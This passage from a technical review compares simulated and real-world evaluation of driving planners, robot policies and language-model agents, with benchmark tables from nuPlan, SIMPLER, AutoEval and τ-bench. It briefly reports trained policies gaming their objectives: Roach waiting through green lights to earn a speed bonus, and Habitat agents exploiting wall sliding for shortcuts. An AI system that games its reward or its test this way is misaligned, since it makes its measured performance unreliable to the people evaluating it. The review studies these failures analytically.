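
| Planner | Type | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
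|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |
| CaRL | Trial and error | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |

PDM-Closed's score fell gradually as traffic grew denser, while the scores of several learned planners collapsed. PlanCNN and another imitator, GC-PGP, scored 61 in dense IDM traffic and 0 in dense SMART traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues describe this drop as a sudden tipping point for learned planners. The rule-based planners often stayed in their lane.

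CaRL trained among IDM cars, and its score fell from 66 to 29 when cars in the next lane stopped behaving like IDM cars. This drop is the study's most direct sign that a planner depended on its training simulator. In one scene, CaRL suddenly changed lanes inside a junction, which led to a crash with another vehicle.

The evidence is thin, though. Each density had only ten scenes, so one crash can lower a score by up to 10 points. CaRL scored 63, 38 and 66 in light, medium and dense IDM traffic, with no obvious reason why medium traffic would be the hardest. The collapse wasn't universal either, since Diffusion Planner did better with SMART cars in dense traffic. Hagedorn and colleagues add that a safe lane change was often impossible in the densest scenes, so a low score there is weak evidence about ordinary driving.

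### A different traffic model and a different result

A month later, *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) introduced another version of nuPlan with learned traffic. It uses a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible path for each car. Many learned planners scored higher in this traffic than in IDM traffic. The table compares the two studies on Test14-hard, with the IDM score first and the learned-traffic score second.

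| Driver | Type | Hagedorn and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human replay | Recording | 69 → 64 | 68.80 → 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 76 → 74 | 75.19 → 67.33 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Rules and imitation | 76 → 72 | 76.07 → 67.44 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 59 → 58 | 60.34 → 73.41 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 68 → 63 | 68.83 → 75.70 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 43 → 41 | 42.80 → 46.13 |

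The IDM scores in the two studies agree closely, so the disagreement comes from the learned traffic. PDM-Closed stayed 16 points ahead of PlanTF in the study by Hagedorn and colleagues but ended up 6 points behind it in nuPlan-R.

The human replay gained 17 points in nuPlan-R and lost 5 with SMART, which suggests that traffic in nuPlan-R stays much closer to the recordings. This follows from nuPlan-R's design. Peng and colleagues let the diffusion model control only the cars that interact most with the planner's car, based on their distance, relative speed and heading, while the others replay their recorded movements. SMART controls the surrounding vehicles more generally, and each departure from the recording can lead to others.

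Planners that imitate recorded driving probably do better in traffic that stays close to the recordings, because an imitator tends to go where the human went and the surrounding cars left room for the human. Scores in *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) fit this explanation. On Val14, PlanTF scored 84.6 among replayed cars and 76.1 among IDM cars, and Diffusion Planner scored 89.6 and 82.7. PDM-Closed's scores differed by less than a point. Neither study of learned traffic tested this explanation directly, for example by varying the number of replayed cars.

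Peng and colleagues interpret their result differently, arguing that rule-based planners had benefited from the simplified IDM traffic and that realistic traffic reveals the strengths of learned planners. Both explanations could be partly right. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) notes that Test14-hard also puts PDM-Closed at a disadvantage, because the benchmark's creators selected the scenes where that planner did worst.

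It isn't clear which traffic is more realistic. Peng and colleagues report that the planner's car collided with others in 1.45% of cases in their traffic and 1.75% in traffic from Nexus, the model whose design they adapted. *AutoWorld* (2026) reports a collision rate of 34.5% for Nexus when an outside rule-based planner drove the main car, and 38.3% with a learned planner. The two papers' figures probably differ so much because their set-ups do. *WorldOcc* (2026) also objects that the traffic in nuPlan-R only imitates recorded behaviour. Real drivers sometimes do things the recordings don't contain, especially if the car in front drives as no human would.

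### Moving the planners to new cities

Karnchanachari and colleagues ran an early test of whether planners' performance depends on the city. They trained a version of Urban Driver, an imitation planner, only on data from Las Vegas. When the simulated traffic reacted to it, the planner scored 57 in Las Vegas, 50 in Boston, 32 in Pittsburgh and 18 in Singapore, where people drive on the left.

In *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of five planners trained on nuPlan data and given no further training. They converted drone recordings of traffic into 1,182 nuPlan scenes from San Francisco and the German cities of Munich, Stuttgart, Berlin and Sindelfingen. The new scenes have far more pedestrians and cyclists than the original nuPlan scenes, and include car parks and pedestrian areas.

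Because drones record from above, they also capture road users that a recording car can't detect, such as a cyclist hidden behind a lorry. A simulator built from the car's recording leaves the cyclist out. If a planner then takes a different path from the human driver, it may drive through the space the cyclist occupied in reality without a collision in the simulation.

The table gives the scores with replayed traffic. The last two columns are for the original Val14 scenes with strong errors in the car's controls.

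| Driver | Type | Val14 | New cities | Val14 with jitter | Val14 with drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replay | Recording | 96.39 | 90.71 | – | – |
| CaRL | Trial and error | 93.87 | 72.57 | 88.40 | 87.08 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.84 | 48.07 | 76.46 | 70.45 |
| PLUTO | Imitation and rules | 92.88 | 36.74 | 67.87 | 63.39 |
| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 89.87 | 37.49 | 63.40 | 52.90 |
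| PlanTF | Imitation | 84.27 | 34.00 | 51.97 | 42.69 |

On Val14, the five planners scored within 10 points of each other. In the new cities, CaRL lost 21 points and the others lost 45 to 56. Diffusion Planner did worst in Munich, where its score of 21.50 was 76% below its Val14 score.

Most of the planners failed more often by stopping than by crashing. PlanTF made at least 20% of the human driver's progress in only 52% of scenes, so it scored zero in the other 48%. It avoided causing a collision in 86% of scenes. CaRL made enough progress in 91% of scenes. It avoided causing a collision in 89%, exactly as often as PDM-Closed, so its large lead over PDM-Closed comes from continuing to move rather than from fewer crashes. The score penalizes getting stuck behind a parked van much like hitting it, which matters to a developer who is mainly worried about injuries.

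CaRL's advantage over PDM-Closed also varied by location. In Sindelfingen, which supplied 490 of the 1,182 scenes, CaRL scored 73.51 and PDM-Closed scored 27.22. In Munich the difference was less than a point.

When the surrounding cars used IDM instead of replaying their movements, CaRL scored 70.27 in the new cities and PLUTO's score rose to 63.03, but PLUTO beat CaRL in Berlin and San Francisco. CaRL caused collisions in about 16% of scenes, compared with 11% for PLUTO and 10% for PDM-Closed. Canevaro and colleagues suggest that PLUTO's rule-based safety layer can do more when the surrounding cars use IDM. The ranking of planners in a new city therefore depends partly on the simulated traffic, as it did in nuPlan-R.

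### Errors in steering and acceleration

In the other half of *Shift & Drift*, Canevaro and colleagues changed how the car responds to its controls by adding random errors to the planner's acceleration and steering commands at every step. In one version, called jitter, each error is independent of the last. In the other, called drift, an error fades over about half a second, so a car that pulls to the left keeps doing so for several steps. Drift roughly imitates the effect of crosswinds or misaligned wheels.

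At the strongest setting, the jitter had a standard deviation of 1.5 m/s² in acceleration and 0.3 radians per second in steering rate. The drift used the same nominal settings, but it reduced every planner's performance more, even though its formula makes the typical error at any moment only about half as large. A persistent error carries the car away from its lane, while the car can partly correct a jolt that points left at one step and right at the next.

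Under strong drift, PlanTF lost almost half its score and CaRL lost 7%. In one scene, Diffusion Planner gradually left the centre of its lane and crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed in the middle of its lane. The results are averages of three runs. Diffusion Planner's score under strong drift had a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which is small compared with CaRL's 34-point lead.

In the new cities, strong drift lowered PlanTF's score from 34.00 to 23.07 and CaRL's from 72.57 to 68.63. Canevaro and colleagues describe the effects of new cities and drift as compounding each other. However, PlanTF lost 42 points to drift on the original scenes and only 11 in the new cities, where it had already failed in many scenes without drift and so had fewer points to lose.

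### Why the planner trained in simulation held up

PlanTF, PLUTO and Diffusion Planner, which learned mainly from recordings of people driving real cars, lost far more performance than CaRL when the city or the controls changed. Jaeger and colleagues trained CaRL on 500 million simulated steps in nuPlan, so it should have been the most fragile of the five planners if training in a simulator were the main cause of brittleness.

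The likely reason is that recordings of good drivers lack mistakes, which SAFER's staged mistakes were meant to remedy. An imitator that drifts a metre to one side is in an unfamiliar position, where it is likely to make a larger error. CaRL learned by trial and error, so it left the centre of the lane many times during training and earned more reward when it recovered. Canevaro and colleagues note that the imitators also trained on some artificially disturbed positions, but this wasn't enough to protect them.

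Two other results support this. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports that training with reactive simulated traffic reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on one dataset and 79.5% in dense scenes from another, compared with open-loop training. Jaeger and colleagues also discuss GIGAFLOW, a planner that learned by driving among copies of itself in a simplified simulator with maps from CARLA. It scored 93.8 on nuPlan's Val14 benchmark with reactive traffic, although it had not trained in nuPlan. *Mosaic* (2026) describes it as the leading learned planner.

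A planner trained by trial and error can still learn bad habits. Jaeger and colleagues saw this with Roach, an older planner whose reward included a bonus at each step for driving at the right speed. At a red light the right speed is zero, so the car earned the bonus by standing still. Lights in CARLA have long red phases and short green ones, and some versions of the planner learned to wait through the green light for the next red one.

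CaRL's reward is harder to exploit with such tricks. At each step, the reward is the share of the route the car has just completed, multiplied by factors that shrink if the car speeds or drives uncomfortably. A collision ends the episode, so the car gets no more reward. The car can't collect unlimited reward by waiting, because there is only one route to complete. In nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a small bonus for every step without a serious mistake, because scenes continue after the car has finished its route.

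Part of CaRL's lead may come from its reward. Jaeger and colleagues chose one whose best possible policy is also the best possible policy under the test's score, while the imitators learned to match human drivers. This can't be the whole explanation, because PDM-Closed chooses its plans with a close copy of nuPlan's score and still fell from 92.84 to 48.07. PDM-Closed also shows that a planner can be brittle without having learned from recordings or simulation.

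Canevaro and colleagues also loosened the scoring rules for the new cities. A car could stray 3 metres outside the drivable area before it counted as a violation, instead of 30 centimetres, and the minimum time to a collision fell from 1 second to 0.5. They had a good reason, since the recorded human drivers scored only about 65 under the original rules and about 90 under the new ones. But this means that scores from Val14 and the new cities are not on the same scale. The planners' scores would probably have dropped more under stricter rules. The looser limits on driving in the wrong direction may also have helped CaRL, which used the opposite lane to pass parked vehicles when most other planners stayed behind them.

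The comparison includes only one planner that learned by trial and error, CaRL. Canevaro and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of its reward, its practice in simulation and its flexibility. CaRL also trained in two kinds of traffic, one with replayed cars and one with reacting cars.

Finally, the new cities and faulty controls were still in nuPlan, where CaRL had trained. The simulator represents the car by its geometry and doesn't model tyres losing their grip, so a planner that had learned to corner too fast for real tyres would keep its score in all of these tests. Pedestrians also follow their recorded paths, so they don't step back from a car that comes too close. The tests provide good evidence that training in simulation can make a planner less sensitive to new streets and imprecise controls, but no evidence of how it would perform in a real car.

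### Adding simulated cases to real recordings

Developers can combine recordings of real driving with simulated examples of situations that are rare on real roads.

Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *RoboTron-Sim*, used the CARLA simulator to add about 47,500 scenes to nuScenes, a dataset of real driving. Only 12% of the nuScenes training scenes are at night and 20% in rain, compared with 41% and 52% of the simulated scenes. Some of the simulated scenes show dangerous events, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. Their planner is a language model that also accepts images. Its instructions include the city and whether the scene is real or simulated, and a separate component gives it the cameras' positions on the car.

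Xiao and colleagues report that, on difficult real scenes, their method reduced the distance between the planned and recorded paths by 48.1% and the collision rate by 45.8%. Mixing simulated and real data without these additions helped much less. It reduced the average distance error of their basic language model from 1.03 to 0.91 metres, and that of an older planner, VAD, by only about 1% on difficult scenes. The simulated data therefore seems to have been most useful when the planner could distinguish it from the real data.

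However, the test was open-loop, so a "collision" means only that the planned path would have touched something in the recording. A planner can predict human drivers very well and still drive badly, as PDM-Open did. The result is good evidence that simulated practice can improve predictions on real images of difficult scenes, but weaker evidence that it makes driving safer.

In *SimScale*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2025) built simulated examples from real recordings. They moved the car off its recorded path, for instance by up to 2 metres sideways, and generated the camera images it would have received from there. The surrounding cars used IDM. One of two automatic experts then supplied a path for the planner to imitate. The cautious expert looked for a similar human manoeuvre that led back towards the recorded path. The other was PDM-Closed, which had access to the exact state of the scene.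 These examples give a planner that learns by imitation practice in recovering from mistakes, which it doesn't get from ordinary recordings.

Tian and colleagues kept about 100,000 real scenes fixed and added increasing amounts of simulated data. All three types of planner they tested improved smoothly as the simulated data grew. The examples from PDM-Closed were more useful than the cautious ones, even though they looked less like human driving. The simulated data was also more effective when the other traffic could react.

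Training on simulated examples from Tian and colleagues raised scores by up to 8.6 points on a test called navhard and 2.9 points on another called navtest, both on a scale of 0 to 100. Navhard starts with 244 difficult real scenes but continues with 4,164 artificial ones, whose images come from the same kind of rendering as the new training data. Some of the gain on navhard could therefore come from familiarity with rendered images. Tian and colleagues also used the tests' scoring formula to filter their simulated examples, which may have tailored the training to the tests.

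Navtest gives cleaner evidence about real images because all of its 12,146 scenes are real. It belongs to NAVSIM, a family of tests in which, as *ASSCG* (2026) explains, the planner produces a single four-second plan per scene. The surrounding traffic doesn't react to that plan, so the 2.9-point gain shows that the planner makes better short plans from real camera images, but not how it would handle other drivers' responses.

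## The same robot policy tested in simulation and on hardware

CaRL's tests all took place in nuPlan, so they couldn't reveal the effects of anything nuPlan leaves out. In a paired trial, researchers run the same policy on the same task in a simulator and on a physical machine, and score both the same way. The difference between the scores includes the effects of things the simulator leaves out, such as worn gears, glare and late commands, even if no one thought to look for them.

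Testing a policy both in simulation and on hardware shows how much the simulator overestimates or underestimates its real performance. Researchers need to test several policies this way to find out whether the simulator can be used to choose between them. Physical trials are slow, so many studies compare fewer than ten policies, and their results can depend heavily on which ones they include.

### Agents that slid along simulated walls

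In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested whether results from Habitat, a popular simulator of building interiors, hold on a real robot. They trained nine navigation agents by trial and error in scanned buildings, for 500 million steps each. Each agent had to drive to a given point and stop within 20 cm of it. The agents differed in their sensors and in the settings of the training simulator.

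The researchers then placed cardboard boxes in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room, scanned it with a 3D camera and loaded the scan into Habitat. They did this for three arrangements of the boxes, with five routes in each. Every agent drove every route three times in the simulator and three times on a small wheeled robot, for a total of 810 runs. The real runs took about 40 hours.

They judged the simulator by the correlation between the agents' simulated and real scores. If agent i scores sᵢ in simulation and rᵢ in reality, and the averages over all agents are s̄ and r̄, the correlation is

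Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(rᵢ − r̄) / √[Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(rᵢ − r̄)²].

The Pearson correlation coefficient equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, 0 if there is no linear relation, and −1 if they lie on a falling straight line.

Under the settings from a public Habitat contest in 2019, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. All but one of the agents succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their real success rates varied widely. Simulated scores bunched near 100% give little information about which agent is better.

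The simulated scores were high partly because of how Habitat handled collisions. An agent that drove into a wall at an angle slid along it, whereas the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. The agents learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts. The simulator also measured each slide as a straight line between its end points, even if that line went through the wall, so some routes counted as shorter than the shortest possible route.

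Kadian and colleagues tried 22 versions of the test simulator, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the agent's movements. The version with no sliding and no movement errors had the highest correlation, 0.844. They also used a score that gives less credit for a success if the agent took a detour. On this score the correlation rose from 0.603 to 0.875, and the number of pairs of agents ranked in the wrong order fell from 9 to 5 out of 36.

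The optimiser's curse probably makes the figure of 0.844 somewhat too high, because the researchers chose the best of 22 versions using the same nine agents. Oddly, the best version had no movement errors, even though the real robot makes them. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of these errors didn't match the robot's.

Removing the sliding also changed the simulator's average error from an overestimate to an underestimate. On the detour-adjusted score, which runs from 0 to 1, the original simulator's scores were too high for eight of the nine agents, and 0.10 too high on average. The corrected simulator's scores were too low for seven agents, and 0.05 too low on average. In both versions, the agent with the highest score was also the best on the real robot, although it led by only 0.01 in the original version.

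### A perfect ranking with wrong scores

Simulated scores can correlate highly with real ones and still be far from them. Suppose a developer tests four policies for the delivery robot in the building and in three simulators. The table gives the percentage of successful deliveries.

| | Building | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Simulator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70 | 95 | 70 | 30 |
| Policy B | 60 | 85 | 58 | 60 |
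| Policy C | 58 | 83 | 60 | 58 |
| Policy D | 30 | 55 | 30 | 70 |
| Average overestimate | – | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| Correlation with the building | – | 1 | 0.995 | −0.81 |
| Ranking error | – | 0 | 1 | 34.5 |

Simulator 1 ranks the policies perfectly but overrates each of them by 25 points. This makes it ideal for choosing a policy but misleading for deciding whether that policy is good enough to deploy. Simulator 3 has the right average score but gives the worst policy its highest score.

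The ranking error in the last row comes from Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, who call it the mean maximum rank violation. If the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the violation is the difference between their real scores. Otherwise it is zero. The ranking error takes the largest violation for each policy and averages these over all N policies:

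(1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ violation(i, j).

Simulator 2 swaps the order of policies B and C, which differ by 2 points in the building. The largest violations for the four policies are therefore 0, 2, 2 and 0, which average 1. In Simulator 3 they are 40, 30, 28 and 40, which average 34.5.

Li and colleagues introduced this measure because correlation has two weaknesses. It falls if the relation between simulated and real scores is curved, even when the ranking is perfect. It is also unstable when the policies perform about equally well in reality, because small chance differences in the real trials can then change it a lot. A rank correlation solves the first problem but treats swapping two nearly equal policies the same as swapping a good one and a bad one. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) makes similar points, and *SimFoundry* (2026) reports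 both correlation and ranking error. Neither measure detects the 25-point overestimate in Simulator 1, so a study also needs to report the simulated and real scores.

### Simulators built to match a real set-up

Li and colleagues built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing robot arms that pick up objects or open drawers. Unlike the policies in the Habitat study above, these policies learn from recordings of real robots. The simulator is used only to test them, so they could not have learned its errors.

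The researchers adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it followed recorded commands as the real one did. They also pasted a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied the colours of the real objects and arm. They only approximated other details, such as friction and centre of mass, because they aimed to rank policies correctly without copying the scene exactly.

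On three groups of tasks with a Google robot, the correlation averaged 0.924 and the ranking error 0.056 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ranking error is based on the largest difference in real success rate between each policy and any other that the simulation placed in the wrong order relative to it. These differences averaged 5.6 percentage points. A version that averaged scores over many randomly varied backgrounds, lighting conditions and textures did worse, with a correlation of 0.778 and a ranking error of 0.143. Randomised scenes can make a policy more robust in training, but here they made the test less accurate, because some policies coped with the unfamiliar images much better than others.

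Making the simulated images only partly realistic didn't reliably help. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, the ranking error was 0.087 with no visual matching, rose to 0.142 when the researchers matched the background and drawer but not the arm, and fell to 0.050 when they matched all three. They suspect that inconsistencies within an image can harm a policy's performance.

SIMPLER also predicted some kinds of brittleness. On the real robot, new table tops in a plain colour lowered the success of two policies by 4% on average, and patterned ones lowered it by 25%. In simulation, the losses were 2% and 24%.

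The choice of policies probably made the high correlation easier to achieve. Three of the six were the same model at different stages of training, one of them from the very beginning. Almost any simulator would show that a barely trained policy is worse than a finished one.

Other studies report that simulators can rank policies trained on real data. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) found that real performance had a correlation of −0.475 with scores on a general simulated benchmark, but 0.895 with scores in simulations designed for the same tasks as the real trials. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated scores for picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real tasks in RoboArena, a shared project for testing robot policies. Opening and closing things had fewer real trials and less certain results.

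In *WorldComposer* (2026), simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.91 and were close to equal, so the simulator predicted both the scores and the ranking. Each data point is one of four types of policy at one level of difficulty. Part of the correlation may therefore come from harder versions of a task being harder both in simulation and on hardware, which is easier to predict than which policy is better.

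### When the simulator underrates a policy

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues (2025), in *AutoEval*, tested SIMPLER with six published policies. They used SIMPLER's existing kitchen sink scene and followed its instructions to build a new scene with a drawer. The tasks were to open and close the drawer, and to move a toy eggplant from the sink to a basket and back. Each policy attempted each task 50 times in simulation and 50 times on a real arm under human supervision. The table gives the simulated success rate in per cent, followed by the real one. The last three rows are calculated from these results.

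| Policy | Open drawer | Close drawer | Eggplant to basket | Eggplant to sink |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64 → 80 | 4 → 92 | 2 → 2 | 0 → 0 |
| Open π₀ | 68 → 48 | 48 → 90 | 90 → 14 | 12 → 94 |
| Octo | 6 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 12 → 0 | 6 → 0 |
| SuSIE-LL | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| SuSIE | 0 → 4 | 82 → 26 | 14 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| MiniVLA | 60 → 64 | 46 → 98 | 20 → 76 | 4 → 0 |
| Average | 33 → 33 | 30 → 51 | 23 → 15 | 4 → 16 |
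| Correlation | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.85 |
| Ranking error (points) | 15 | 46 | 22 | 0 |

The policy Open π₀ put the eggplant in the sink in 6 of 50 simulated attempts and in 47 of 50 real ones. A developer who required a simulated success rate of 50% before using the real arm would have rejected a policy that almost always worked on this task. When the policy had to move the eggplant the other way, the simulation overestimated its success by almost as much, with 45 successes in simulation and 7 in reality.

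Open π₀'s simulated score on the sink task was 82 points too low, but it still ranked first because all the other policies scored even lower in simulation. The ranking error is therefore zero, and the correlation is 0.85. The ranking was less reliable on the other tasks. A developer who relied on the simulated scores to choose a policy for closing the drawer would have picked SuSIE, which has a real success rate of 26%, over MiniVLA, which has a real success rate of 98%.

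Across the 24 combinations of policy and task, the success rate was higher in simulation than on hardware for nine, lower for eight and identical for seven. Nearly all of those seven were complete failures in both settings. On average, the simulator slightly underestimated success, with an overall rate of 22.5% against 28.7% on hardware.

Zhou, Atreya and colleagues conclude that the remaining differences between simulation and reality affect some policies more than others. They didn't isolate the cause in each case, and part of the error on the drawer tasks could come from how they built that scene. However, the basket task, which had the lowest correlation of the four, comes from the original SIMPLER.

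AutoEval automates trials on real robots. A learned model classifies each attempt as a success or failure, and a learned or scripted policy puts the objects back for the next attempt. One robot station can run about 850 attempts in 24 hours, and in a day-long test a person had to step in only three times. The automatic scores had a correlation of 0.942 with those from human-run trials.

Real scores on this system also vary when the same policy is tested repeatedly. The researchers tested one policy on the drawer nine times in a row, with 50 attempts each time. The first seven scores stayed within about 10 points of their typical level, but then performance fell because the inexpensive arm's motors had overheated. The robots now rest for 20 minutes every six hours. Because real scores depend on the particular machine and its condition, a difference of a few points between simulation and reality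 may not be an error in the simulator, but chance and hot motors can't explain a difference between 6 and 47 successes out of 50.

### A video game played through a camera

The next two studies tested policies that learned in simulation. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Zhou, Tavallaie and colleagues, 2026) used the video game Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. In the simulation, the agent receives the game's images directly, and the game waits for each action. In the full hardware version, a camera films the game on another computer's screen, and the agent sends its commands through a device that acts as a keyboard. The game doesn't wait, and each key press lasts 116 milliseconds.

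They also built an intermediate version with a camera, in which the game still waits for the agent. They trained one agent in each version for 10 million steps, which took 0.3 days in simulation, 8.2 days with the camera and 19.1 days with the full hardware. The scores come from 100 test games and use the scale

(agent's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score),

so 0 means random play and 1 means the level of an average human. The figures are averages over the middle half of the games.

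| Where the agent trained | Simulation | Camera only | Full hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.61 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Camera only | – | 0.65 | – |
| Full hardware | – | – | 0.49 |

The agent trained in the simulator scored more than eleven times the human level in simulation but was hardly better than random play on the hardware. The camera alone was enough to cause this drop, although its images were only slightly blurred, darker and distorted, and a person could still play from them. The rules of the game were the same in both settings, so the simulator's transitions were not the problem.

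The two agents that trained with a camera were just as sensitive. Moving the cropped part of the camera image up by 5 pixels lowered their scores from 0.65 and 0.49 to 0.02. Training on real hardware therefore didn't prevent brittleness, probably because the camera had stayed in almost the same position throughout.

This is an extreme result from one game, with one agent per version and a standard learning algorithm. The researchers didn't vary the brightness or position of the simulated images during training. The experiment shows what can happen without such precautions, but it didn't test how well simulation-trained agents can do with them.

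### Drones that fly through narrow gaps

In *Precise Aggressive Aerial Maneuvers with Sensorimotor Policies*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation, then used it to fly a real drone without further training. The drone is 10 cm tall and has to fly through a tilted rectangular gap of 20 by 60 cm, which leaves 5 cm on either side, using only its own sensors.

The policy succeeded in 29 of 30 real flights through gaps tilted sideways by up to 60 degrees, and in 27 of 30 at steeper angles. A separate policy for gaps that lean forwards or backwards succeeded in all 15 flights at 30 degrees, 12 of 15 at 45 degrees and 11 of 15 at 60 degrees. The first policy could also follow and fly through a gap that a person was moving by hand, although it had trained only on stationary gaps.

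The drone's results probably differ from the Breakout agent's partly because a program reduces each camera image to a mask before the policy receives it. The mask shows only the gap's illuminated frame and looks much the same in simulation and reality. When the frame was unlit and a learned program had to find it, the policy still succeeded in most trials from 2 to 4 metres away, but it failed more often from further away, where the masks were worse.

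Training also included random pushes on the drone and random errors in its response to commands. To test the effect of leaving these out, Wu and colleagues flew the real drone in an empty space and gave it computer-generated images of a gap, so that a mistake wouldn't break the propellers. Without either kind of variation, the success rate dropped significantly at tilts of 60 and 80 degrees. Policies that received the drone's exact position and speed hardly lost any performance, so the variation mattered most when the policy had to infer the drone's motion from images.

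Tracks with two or three gaps close together are harder. On one, the gaps are only 80 cm apart and their tilts differ by about 75 degrees. The real drone flew through all the gaps on six such tracks. On two of them, the researchers compared its path with the simulated one and found only small differences that didn't build up. But they also report that a policy that completes a track in simulation may fail in matched real conditions. A small error at one gap leaves the drone in the wrong position or at the wrong speed for the next, with little room to recover.

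The size of the gap determines how much error the drone can tolerate. In another test with computer-generated images, policies that relied on the camera did about as well as those with exact information when the gap was 23 cm high. At 17 cm, the camera policies did clearly worse on steep tilts. At 14 cm, which leaves 2 cm on either side, both kinds mostly failed. The same simulator can therefore be accurate enough for one gap but not for a slightly narrower one.

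### Shorter instructions for a robot arm

Some studies measure how much a change in conditions lowers performance in simulation and on hardware. In *VAGUEBENCH*, Qu, Fu and colleagues (2026) shortened the instructions for household robots controlled by models that process images and language, for example from "heat up the bread with the microwave" to "heat the bread". Three people checked that each short version still described the same task and could be carried out.

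Across 1,303 pairs of instructions in a simulated home, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate fell from 43.5% to 28.4%. On a real arm controlled by a model of the same family and size, it fell from 50% to 10% when "put the two earphones from red and blue cubes on the table" became "put the earphones on the table". The researchers say that visual noise and similar-looking objects made the drop larger on the real arm.

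The success rate fell by 40 points on the real arm and 15 in simulation when the instruction was reworded, but this isn't good evidence that simulation understates the problem. The real test had one task and ten trials per instruction, and successes fell from five to one. If the wording made no difference, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in seven. The simulated tasks were also different, so the two tests weren't truly paired, and the model hadn't learned to plan in the simulator.

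### Accuracy for one kind of policy

The evidence from hardware is easier to explain if how accurately a simulator predicts real performance depends on the kind of policy as well as the simulator. Training by trial and error in a simulator favours behaviour that works better there than on hardware, but training on real recordings doesn't. A policy trained on recordings may do badly in the simulator because the images and physics are unfamiliar, which is probably why OpenVLA closed the simulated drawer in only 2 of 50 attempts.

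Kadian and colleagues' results allow a rough check, within one simulator, of whether agents learn to exploit its flaws. Three of their agents trained with sliding walls and six without. On the detour-adjusted score, the original simulator overestimated the real-world performance of the first group by 0.16 on average and the second by 0.08. This fits with the first group having learned to exploit the sliding, but the groups are small and also differed in how much random movement error they trained with.

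The same results suggest that exploiting sliding did less harm to the agents' real-world performance than to the simulator's forecasts of it. Kadian and colleagues write that policies that rely on sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but on the real robot, the agents trained with sliding averaged 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the others. Among the three agents that used only a colour camera, the one trained with sliding did best by a wide margin.

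Two policies trained on the same real data can also react differently to the same flaw in a simulator. Octo-Base never picked up a can in SIMPLER when the simulated arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of attempts with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was much less sensitive to the colours. Li and colleagues then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and found the same difference between the two policies. With the incorrect colours, the simulator was therefore a poor test of Octo-Base but still a reasonable test of RT-1-X.

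If a developer validates a simulator with policies trained on real recordings and then uses it to train a new policy by trial and error, the correlation between simulated and real scores may not hold for the new policy. Over millions of training steps, it may have learned to exploit simulator errors that never affected the other policies. The developer therefore needs to test the new policy both in simulation and on hardware, although a few paired trials may be enough to correct its simulated score.

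## Language-model agents tested with simulated users and with people

Testing an agent that changes flight bookings on real customers is slow and expensive, so a second language model usually plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the same tasks with people and with language models as customers. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with language models.

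### How a language model plays the customer

The tasks came from τ-bench, a benchmark with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. As *τ-bench* (2024) explains, the agent has a written company policy and a set of tools, which are commands that read or change a database of orders or flights. The model playing the customer has a prompt that describes a person and a problem, such as an air purifier to return. It can't see the agent's tool calls, and the agent can't see the prompt, so the agent has to ask for what it needs. When the conversation ends, a program calculates the score

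r = r_action × r_output,

where both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 only if the final database is identical to the single correct outcome, and the second only if the agent's messages contained all the information the customer needed. An agent that refunds the right purifier to the wrong card scores 0.

Recorded conversations can't replace the simulated customer because, like replayed traffic, they don't respond to what the agent does. Training needs far more conversations than testing does. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) gives cost and safety as reasons to simulate them, as in driving and robotics.

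### The same agent with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three people per task. They then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose models than with people. The 14-point gap is the largest of many, so it isn't typical, but it is well beyond chance. With 495 human conversations, chance could move the agent's 63.6% success rate with people by about 4 points either way.

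The simulated customers wrote differently. The table compares GPT-4o, one of the 31 models, with the participants.

| Share of the customer's messages | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 1.0% | 29.0% |
| Contain a polite phrase | 49.0% | 15.3% |
| Express uncertainty | 14.6% | 7.3% |
| Switch to another request or approach | 19.1% | 8.4% |

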